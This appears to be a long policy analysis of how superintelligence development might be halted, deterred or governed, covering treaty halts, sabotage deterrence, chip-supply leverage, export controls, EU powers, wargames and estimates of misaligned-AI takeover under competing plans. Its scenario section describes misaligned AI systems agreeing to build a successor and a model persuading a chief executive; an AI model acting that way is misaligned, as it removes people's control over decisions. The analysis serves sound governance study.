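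Axios summarised *AI 2040* on its release as arguing that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. On that view, a halt is mainly a way to buy time, and a plan that includes how to proceed afterwards has an advantage. MIRI's researchers put more weight on the chance that ten years will not be enough.

### A simple rule that ends the race

Inspectors can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the resulting model will be able to do. A limit on size therefore requires less judgement than Plan A, where the dispute over continual learning ends in an argument between two presidents. Officials still have to judge which research is forbidden and which exemptions to grant.

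The treaty would also take away company heads' power to race without taking away their companies. They could keep their chips and sell existing services, but could not pull ahead of a rival with a larger model, so a careful company would lose nothing to a reckless one by stopping. Scher contrasts this with a plan to stay ahead of China, which he thinks might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

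An early halt might require less surveillance than Plan A. According to Scher and colleagues, checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. Once AI systems can automate AI research, governments would have to monitor both.

### Lost benefits and the case for a shorter pause

A halt would deprive people of any benefits that more capable AI might have brought. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and financial markets and the end of America's technological lead. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable by the standards regulators apply to other dangers, such as nuclear power.

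That will not persuade people who think the chance is far lower. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, finds *AI 2040* so implausible that he struggles to know where to begin, and he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. He was objecting to Plan A, but his objection applies more strongly to a halt, which would mean giving up more.

Others accept the danger but think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help might not solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to trust either kind. They consider such a plan an irresponsible gamble, though they do not claim that it must fail.

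One *AI 2040* author thinks researchers probably cannot solve alignment without also improving AI algorithms. If so, the officials who decide which research to ban could delay the discoveries needed to end the halt. They would then have more influence over its length than their role in the treaty suggests.

### Abuse, hidden projects and a renewed race

Governments could abuse the power to track chips, examine training data and question scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider the present course worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might be controlled by one to ten people. They would keep the new powers narrow and divide them between countries. MIRI adds that lasting authoritarian rule would be a greater danger if a halt came after a US national project, when one country already dominated.

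They compare a halt with a largely unregulated race. This does not show that a halt is safer in this respect than Plan A, which also prevents any one company from building superintelligence in the near future.

Hidden projects matter more under a halt than under Plan A, because licensed developers are not moving ahead of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, but are unsure whether they could find one of 1,000. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days but would take more than three years to complete a run a hundred times larger. A small secret cluster could easily break the treaty but would struggle to reach superintelligence unless algorithms improved, so the research ban has to hold as well.

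If a major power openly abandoned the treaty, it could start racing with the chips it already had. Destroying those chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would keep both so that people could keep using existing AI, and would let the council cap the production of new chips. They are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to use force would be enough, but concede that they may not have found the best balance.

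They also concede that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty in 2025, and they outline a path that begins with smaller steps. Its second stage includes secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials, much like the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026. The two governments negotiate limits on training in the third stage, which take effect only in the fourth.

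## States that can block others: sabotage, chip supply and middle powers

A government can hold up frontier AI development without a treaty or a frontier developer of its own, for example by sabotaging a data centre, withholding chips or keeping a model out of its market. One way to compare these powers is by whether a government acting alone could use each one to delay a training run by six months. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, a delay that long would erase the American lead over China.

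### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance, and that a government that expected this would have less reason to race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

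They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government would strike before the rival's project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Recursion could put one country far ahead or produce a system that nobody controls, so even that country's allies would have reason to fear it.

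A government would escalate in steps, which gives its rival chances to back down:

- spying on the project
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run
- open cyberattacks
- physical attacks on data centres
- wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

For the threat to keep the peace, governments would have to explain these steps to each other in advance and discuss what would provoke them. They would also build data centres far from cities and let each other see some of what happens inside. Barnett and Scher add that security must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for a rival state to see a project's progress and disrupt it.

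### Seeing the danger in time

Governments may not be able to tell when a rival's AI project has become dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, although the United States had been watching China's AI progress for years.

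Each side would also try to hide its progress, and the spying needed to monitor a rival looks much like the spying needed to copy it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis finds this circular, because a government would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to begin with espionage and move towards verification. That seems plausible for large data centres, which satellites can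 find, but less so for the research done inside them.

The limits that would trigger sabotage are also unclear. Companies automate research gradually, so no single step may seem worth a confrontation. Abecassis also worries that full automation could lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that threats can work without exact limits. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. But a national blackout would be much easier to recognise than automated research.

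### Whether sabotage would work

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the model. Destroying the hardware is harder to undo, but an attacker may not reach enough of it. Abecassis gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit.

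Suppose a training run would take six months and an attack destroyed 11 per cent of its chips. If the developer couldn't replace them, the run would take about 6.7 months (6 ÷ 0.89), a delay of three weeks. The attacker would have to destroy half the chips to delay the run by six months.

A delay might not deter a determined government. Hendrycks and Khoja quote researchers at the think tank RAND, who argue that a government loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a government would still have to spend heavily on defences, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Abecassis thinks that a government hoping for world dominance would accept delays, so others would have to threaten targets beyond AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

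*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns of a similar escalation if data centres become hard to sabotage, because rivals could then threaten them only with missiles. A company that wants to pause faces a trade-off, since good security protects its lead from theft but may leave a foreign government with no peaceful way to stop it.

The United States or China could probably delay a training run by six months with missile strikes on its data centres, since no developer could quickly replace half of a very large cluster. Such strikes would risk nuclear war. A single covert attack would be safer but would probably cause too short a delay, and repeated attacks could lead to the escalation that *AI 2040* imagines in its Plan B. A state with a weak AI programme has fewer options. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost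 hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models.

Other strategists want to make sabotage less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. MAIM, in contrast, works only while projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller think it is dangerous to believe that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The choice between resilience and MAIM depends largely on whether that belief is right. Resilience would be the safer policy if a country could recover from coming second, but otherwise its leaders would still want a way to stop a rival that was ahead.

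### Who could stop a new data centre

A supplier can delay a data centre by stopping deliveries, without attacking anything. The table shows the main suppliers and their approximate market shares for 2025. It applies only to training runs that need new chips, because stopping deliveries does not disable chips already in use.

| Supplier | What it provides | Share of the market | Government over it | Could it alone delay the run by six months? |
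|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest chip patterns | 100% | Netherlands | Unlikely at first, because chip makers already have machines |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | About 90% of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | Probably |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | About 80% together | South Korea | Probably, if both stopped |
| Nvidia | AI chip designs | Well over half of AI chips | United States | Probably, for developers without another source |
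| Power companies | Electricity | Varies by place | Local and national regulators | Sometimes, at a single site |

ASML has the most complete monopoly, but a halt in its sales would take effect slowly because TSMC could keep making chips on the machines it already owns. TSMC would run into trouble sooner if ASML also stopped maintaining those machines. If TSMC stopped deliveries, AI developers would be affected within months. Google designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do, but it still needs another company to manufacture them.

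Electricity seems to be a weaker constraint than chips. A TSMC executive quoted in the technology newsletter Stratechery said cloud companies had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier. They told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

A developer could get around a cut in chip supply for a while by moving chips from serving customers to training. Someone who wanted to stop a training run under way would therefore need control over the data centre. Withholding chips does more to limit the size of later runs.

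The governments in the table would also suffer serious harm if they used this power against the United States. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts American troops. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a way to restrict the company's sales.

So far the Netherlands has used its power largely as the United States wanted, by keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of China. According to a commentary from Bond University, the Dutch government accepted the cost because it assumed the United States was a reliable partner. President Trump's tariff threats over Greenland have tested that assumption. If the Dutch government stopped trusting the United States, it might be less willing to restrict sales to China. Relaxing those restrictions would be easier than cutting off American customers.

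### American export controls in late 2026

The United States has used its power over chips more than any other government. It began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Before its latest rule, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

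Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres. Rented access could account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to figures from the American think tank Institute for Progress cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that a new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give these companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also extends licensing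 to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with similar computing speed. At that rate, 750 H100s would need about five months to train a similar model. The rule therefore lets Chinese developers rent enough compute to train a useful model, but probably far too little to train a frontier one.

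If a Chinese company lost a quarter of its compute, a six-month run would take eight months. A company that rented most of its chips abroad would lose more time, unless it obtained a licence or found chips inside China. So the new rule alone would probably not delay a typical Chinese developer by six months, although several years of controls together may have done so.

Enforcement is another weakness. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The controls also depend on what officials choose to approve. Three people told The Information that the head of the bureau that runs the controls had pressed staff to speed up sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports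 to China*). Influence over supply therefore lies with a few executive-branch officials, who can loosen the controls as well as tighten them.

### What middle powers could demand

Middle powers are countries that have substantial economies or important industries but cannot match the United States or China in AI. They have little hope of outspending either. Brookings puts private AI investment in the United States at nearly $286 billion in 2025 and expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026.

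In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Chatham House therefore looks for ways to gain influence without matching that spending. One is for a country to specialise until it is indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) calls for small groups of countries to combine complementary strengths. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that the EU work with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India.

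These countries have an advantage in talent. More than 80 per cent of top AI researchers come from mid-sized economies, according to the University of Oxford. But a government cannot easily recall citizens who work in California, so talent gives it less leverage over a training run than a chip factory would.

Forethought proposes a bargain, "chips for frontier access", in which middle powers keep supplying the United States and receive frontier AI in return. The United States might break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed their chips. To prevent this, Forethought suggests giving the middle powers kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if they lost access. It credits the idea to AI Futures Project, whose Plan A uses a similar threat, called mutually assured compute destruction, between the United States and China.

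A coalition that included Taiwan and South Korea could impose a six-month delay on a training run that needed new chips, if its members stayed united. Taiwan could probably do this alone, so the coalition would mainly add protection, because Washington would find it harder to punish several allies at once. A coalition without the chip-making countries would have little power over training.

Working kill switches could stop even an AI effort that used only existing chips, but the United States would have to agree to install them. Forethought expects such an agreement to become realistic only after governments have grasped how much is at stake. By then, an American president might be close enough to superintelligence to refuse.

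### What the EU can do to a model provider

The EU's AI Act has set duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model directly, including through access to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.

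The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Its managers might still choose to pay that if they thought complying would put them six months behind their competitors.

These powers mostly concern models that providers place on the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. Officials may therefore learn of a large training run before it ends. But the Act exempts research and development before a model's release, so the Commission cannot order a company in California to stop training. The Commission's powers also might not cover a model that the company uses only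 for its own research.

The Commission could lawfully keep a model away from Europeans for six months or longer. The model's provider might delay a training run to avoid losing such a large market, but it could also continue training and sell the model elsewhere. Europe's most direct power over training comes from ASML's chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides whether to license their export.

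## Role-playing exercises and scenario workshops

When strategists write a scenario, they decide what every president and company head does. In a role-playing exercise, separate teams make those choices without knowing all of each other's plans, and a referee decides the results. AI Futures Project used such exercises while writing *AI 2027*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a different exercise, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

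### How Intelligence Rising works

Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team can take two policy actions and also decides which AI research to fund. The policy actions can be almost anything, from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan.

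Each team commits to its choices before learning what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep an action secret, in which case the facilitator decides the outcome privately. If the Chinese team tries to steal Alphabet's research, for example, the facilitator considers each side's score for cyber power and rolls dice. Alphabet's players may not find out about a successful theft until near the end of the game.

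In the game, AI advances through four levels, the last of which is roughly AGI. Companies release products along the way that cause problems such as disinformation or unemployment, and a global stability score tends to fall if governments do not deal with these problems. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, but later found the game's pace more accurate than their forecasts.

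A team that deploys AI at the highest level rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach that level on the final turn, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If two teams each had an 80 per cent chance of a safe system, the chance that both systems were safe would be 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8).

### Companies and governments in the game

The companies almost always raced when research was public. They told governments how important safety was, but put most of their own research into making AI more capable. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave a team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew about the risks.

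Real companies were more cautious in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models. The game's rules may explain part of the difference. A team that waits on the last turn may give up its chance to win, whereas a real company expects to still be in business the following year. The models delayed in 2026 were also much less valuable than the AI at the end of the game.

The Chinese government and its company usually acted as one team. American companies sided with their government but often deceived it, and wanted favours such as lighter regulation in return for their help. Late in a game, the US government tended to partner with companies instead of nationalising them. The companies often kept the final decision on deployment, while the government protected them with its armed forces.

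This result differs from *AI 2027*, where the president sits on the Oversight Committee. American players very rarely used the Defense Production Act to take control of companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that by this stage the companies had enough money and public influence to avoid this.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Compute was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan in about a third of the more recent games. Disrupting the chip supply slowed but did not stop AI development, and it made the world less stable.

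### How the better games differed

Games that ended well usually involved cooperation between governments. Players also did better when they paused before AGI and used the time to check that their AI was safe, though the facilitators consider such pauses "perhaps less realistic". Players had the best chances when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and signed an agreement with strong verification, but even then they usually had to roll dice at the end.

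In almost every game, at least one team argued for safety, but many of those games still ended badly. Nationalisation helped governments coordinate, especially when they also had an international agreement, so company teams had less independence in some of the more promising games.

Agreements often broke down. The facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating easier if the players had put little effort into verification. At least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated. This is only weak support for *AI 2040*'s emphasis on verification, because the facilitators had designed the game so that verification mattered.

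The facilitators also came to believe that an agreement has to guarantee each country's independence after someone builds the most advanced AI. Without that guarantee, a government losing the race may see its rival's success as an existential threat and feel justified in attacking. The facilitators do not report how many games ended well, so readers cannot tell how much any of these measures improved the odds of a good outcome.

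### Building scenarios from combinations of factors

Each game follows a single sequence of events. Morphological analysis instead starts with a list of uncertain factors and the values each could take. Analysts then form every combination, discard those that make no sense, and develop a few of the rest into stories.

The Centre for Future Generations used this method for its five scenarios on the future of AI. Its staff started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each factor was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster, so the nine gave 512 combinations.

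The staff then looked for incompatible answers. They ruled out combinations with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, because they doubted that AI would become such a high security priority without that automation. This rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

A smaller example uses three of the nine factors, each framed as a yes-or-no question, which gives eight combinations. The last column lists the think tank's published scenarios that roughly match them.

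| Automated AI research? | US–China arms race? | Binding global agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keep: Plateau or Big AI |
| No | No | Yes | Possible, but unlike any of the five |
| No | Yes | No | Discard |
| No | Yes | Yes | Discard |
| Yes | No | No | Keep: Take-off |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep: Diplomacy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep: Arms race |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible if the agreement ends the race |

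The last row shows that yes-or-no factors leave out the order of events. An agreement that ends an arms race is very different from one that collapses into an arms race, but both would get the same three answers.

The staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised them using comments from 20 experts. The staff had expected an arms race to lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought the rivals might settle into a long standoff. The published scenario has one ending for each outcome.

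Some combinations were left out for reasons unrelated to their likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. Influence over AI might be unusually widespread in those futures, so excluding them makes the set of scenarios look more favourable to central control.

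### Who holds power in the five scenarios

None of the nine factors is directly about who controls the leading developer. One is whether a developer is at least a year ahead, whether it is a private company, a government project or an international consortium. Who holds power therefore depends mostly on how the Centre for Future Generations wrote each story.

| Scenario | Who holds power in the first ending | Who holds power in the second ending |
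|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Large AI companies, with many people using and adapting open models | Hackers can disrupt society; security companies and governments gain power in response |
| Big AI | Five American companies, limited by European and open-source competitors | The same five companies, which can threaten to withdraw from Europe |
| Diplomacy | Treaty governments, which license a few companies | The American and Chinese leaders, under pressure from companies and generals |
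| Arms race | Two governments at war, with military command largely automated | The United States, China and the EU, which watch one another |
| Take-off | AI systems that consult people and mostly act in their interest | Misaligned AI systems, which agree to build a single successor |

In the first ending of Diplomacy, companies can build AI up to a capability limit that governments review each year and can raise by a supermajority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which already inspects nuclear sites, checks that companies comply. The licensed companies pay a 25 per cent tax on AI, but they also become rich and powerful, which worries people.

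The second ending of Arms race gives Europe an unusually large role. The EU and several neutral countries help monitor a truce between the United States and China, and each new crisis leads the two rivals to give the monitors more authority. The EU then argues that it needs its own advanced AI to understand what it is monitoring. The United States and China agree, on condition that they can oversee Europe's AI supply chains.

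In Take-off, people keep formal power but gradually lose real power to AI systems. By 2030 they still hold senior jobs, but mostly approve what the systems recommend. Earlier, the American president asks the leading company, FrontierAI, to release its best model. The company's chief executive resists until the model persuades him to agree.

### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

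The participants considered five scenarios for 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how they chose them from combinations of three factors:

- five possible rates of progress, from a stall to superintelligence
- whether people can reliably control the AI
- whether many developers, two or only one are at the frontier

These give 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3). Cass-Beggs and da Mota exclude futures in which AI stops at AGI, because they expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately, and this leaves 24. They then treat a plateau and continued fast progress as similar, which reduces the number to 18. They also exclude uncontrollable versions of the less capable systems, which leaves 12.

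In the first of the five scenarios, AI stalls near its present level. In the second, advanced AI mostly obeys its users, but society becomes vulnerable to failures and people may gradually lose their role in decisions. In the third and fourth, people can control superintelligence. If rivals each have one, the main danger is a very fast war, whereas a single owner could become a global tyrant. In the fifth, nobody can control superintelligence.

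Cass-Beggs and da Mota think controllable superintelligence is highly unlikely, at least if it arrives soon, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

They recommend that nobody build AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Scientists would estimate the risk, and political institutions would decide how much to accept, ideally after consulting citizens. All the governments with authority over the leading companies would have to cooperate, though other countries could prepare an agreement for those governments to join. The recommendations may not reflect the views of everyone who attended.

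### Players, referees and missing roles

Players in these games rarely hold the jobs they play. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to, but players face no real consequences for starting a war or ruining a company in the game. Apart from eight fully remote games, all but one took place in Europe or the United States. Players usually portrayed China's government as at least as careful about safety as America's, but this is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave.

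The players' politics may also have affected the results. Agreements often suffered after a Republican replaced a Democrat as president, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch between presidents of different parties and may have been acting out a stereotype. In reality, a Republican president agreed to an AI dialogue with China in September 2026.

The facilitators' beliefs also affect the results. The three facilitators whose experience the study draws on helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They set the difficulty of actions such as nationalising a company, and acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of their account relies on memory and on reports they wrote for some clients.

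In these exercises, a group without a team has little chance of gaining influence. In Intelligence Rising, AI researchers are part of a company's research score, along with its data and computing power, so they cannot threaten to quit together as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic do not have teams of their own either. If the US government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may roll dice to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in court, but no player argues the judges' side.

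The designers tried adding other teams to early versions of the game. Teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern its developers had few options and made little difference. This is some evidence that such groups are weak, but the result also depends on what the rules let them do. A Dutch team that could stop servicing chip-making machines might have had more influence. The European scenarios give the EU more to do, perhaps because they were written for European policymakers.

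The scenario sets are also less independent than they look. Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson of Forethought, and the Canadian report's two authors all advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios. If several of these accounts conclude that governments need to cooperate, that may partly be because the same people influenced them.

Supporters can reply that these methods are meant to reveal options and misunderstandings, not to estimate probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered estimating how likely its scenarios were but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. Intelligence Rising can expose assumptions that players did not know they were making. Many players, for example, objected to the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, and in response the facilitators pointed to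 the power of the East India Company in the 1700s.

That reply is fair as long as nobody treats how often something happened in a game as its real-world probability. A plan for a national AI project needs to cover how to respond to an attack by the country in second place, whether that attack occurred in four of the 43 games or in forty.

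## Estimating who decides, given that catastrophe is avoided

Five *AI 2040* authors have estimated the odds that the world will follow each of their plans. One of them, Eli Lifland, also estimated how well each plan would turn out. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of who would be in charge if AI systems do not take over.

Who would be in charge if catastrophe is avoided is a different question from who will probably be in charge. Even if most races to superintelligence would end in disaster, races could still account for more of the good outcomes than a much safer plan would, if races are common and the safer plan is rarely adopted.

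### The formula

Suppose that the world follows exactly one plan from a list. Among the futures that avoid catastrophe, the share in which it followed plan *i* is:

share of plan *i* = P(*i*) × P(avoid | *i*) ÷ the sum of P(*j*) × P(avoid | *j*) over every plan *j*

Here P(*i*) is the chance that the world follows plan *i*, and P(avoid | *i*) is the chance that it avoids catastrophe under that plan. The top of the fraction is the chance that the world follows plan *i* and avoids catastrophe. The bottom is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by any route. The formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for working back from an outcome to its possible sources.

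To compare two plans, we can multiply each plan's probability by its chance of success and compare the products, since both are divided by the same sum. A plan that is four times as likely as another, but half as likely to succeed, accounts for twice as many of the futures that avoid catastrophe.

### The calculation with AI 2040's estimates

The figures below come from "Comparing Possible Plans", Lifland's supplement to *AI 2040*, as Hamamoto reports them. The odds column gives the range of the five authors' estimates, and the calculation uses the midpoint of each range. Lifland's estimates of success are medians across different ways of carrying out a plan.

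| Plan | Authors' odds that it happens | Midpoint | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Share of futures without takeover | Chance of a great future | Share of great futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 9% | 72% | 18% | 42% | 22% |
| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% | 11.5% | 50% | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 16.5% | 45% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
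| C: leader spends its lead | 10–20% | 15% | 40% | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 37.5% | 25% | 27% | 10% | 21% |

In 1,000 imagined futures, the companies race in 375, and about 94 of those races avoid a takeover. Across all five plans, about 350 futures avoid a takeover, so the race accounts for 27 per cent of them (94 of 350). It is the largest single source of futures without a takeover, although three-quarters of races end in one.

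The order changes for great futures. The 375 races produce only about 38 of the roughly 175 great futures. Domestic regulation accounts for the most, and the verified slowdown accounts for about as many as the race, despite being a quarter as likely to happen.

For each plan, the chance of avoiding all three kinds of catastrophe should lie between Lifland's estimates for avoiding a misaligned takeover and for reaching a great future. A future without a misaligned takeover could still contain a dictatorship or a major war. A great future presumably contains neither, but some safe futures would be too disappointing to count as great.

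Proportionally, the two estimates differ most for the race. Of the races that avoid a takeover, 40 per cent lead to a great future (10 ÷ 25), compared with 58 per cent for the verified slowdown (42 ÷ 72). One reason to expect this, according to AI Futures Project, is that even if the companies aligned their systems during a race, a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

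Across the five plans, these figures put the overall chance of avoiding a takeover at about 39 per cent and the chance of a great future at about 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo sounds at least as pessimistic in the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), saying that, all things considered, "we are not going to solve these problems in time."

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The calculation combines five people's odds with one person's estimates of success, so it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. The midpoints are also a crude summary of the odds, and for the race they are misleading. Thomas Larsen puts the chance of Plan D at 50 per cent, while Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean each say 30, Ryan Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25. The midpoint of 37.5 per cent is well above four of the five estimates.

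Whether the race comes first depends almost entirely on how much weight Larsen's estimate gets. With the median of 30 per cent and everything else unchanged, the race and domestic regulation are nearly tied, at 23 and 22 per cent of the futures without a takeover. With Lifland's 25 per cent, the race drops to 20 per cent, level with the verified slowdown and behind domestic regulation at 23 per cent.

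Plan A's share is even less certain. If Plan A has a 3 per cent chance of happening and the race has a 50 per cent chance, Plan A accounts for only 6 per cent of the futures without a takeover. If the chances are 15 and 25 per cent, it accounts for 30 per cent. The range from Kokotajlo's interview is 5 to 20 per cent, but it also covers plans similar to Plan A. Its midpoint would give Plan A a 24 per cent share, almost as much as the race.

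Estimates of how a race would end also differ widely. Hamamoto reports individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, made under somewhat looser assumptions, that range from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Greenblatt). Multiplying each estimate by the same man's odds that the race happens gives a 3 per cent chance of a race without a takeover for Kokotajlo and about 15 per cent for Greenblatt, five times as high. The two nearly agree on how likely the companies are to race, so averaging their figures would hide their most important disagreement, which is over how likely a race is to end in a takeover.

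The list of plans is also incomplete. The midpoints add up to 89.5 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everything else, including the worldwide halt in Plan S. Those other futures would make up 17 per cent of all futures without a takeover if they avoided one 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as Plan A, and 7 per cent if they did no better than the race. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the list also has no plan in which a government takes over the companies without Plan B's campaign against China.

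Lifland's estimates assume that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so he gives about an even chance that it happens before the next president takes office. The table has no row for a president who takes office after the intelligence explosion has begun.

### From plans to decision-makers

The plans describe what happens, so who decides under each one has to be inferred. The obvious inference is that company heads decide in the race and under Plan C, the president decides under Plan B, and the American and Chinese governments decide jointly under Plan A. Under C+, the US government sets the limits and the companies work within them.

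| Who makes the main decisions | Plans | Share of futures without takeover | Share of great futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads | C and D | 44% | 39% |
| The US government | B and C+ | 38% | 40% |
| The US and Chinese governments | A | 18% | 22% |

No group has a majority in either column of the table, and the first two groups are close enough that any of the adjustments above could reverse their order. If the authors' views are roughly right, good futures would come from more than one kind of decision-maker.

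Even that depends on how C+ is classified. The government's rules in that plan might only cause a delay of about two months, after which company heads would make most of the important choices. If C+ counts as a company plan, company heads decide in 65 per cent of the futures without a takeover and 62 per cent of the great ones. Reclassifying C+ changes the results more than replacing Larsen's odds with Lifland's.

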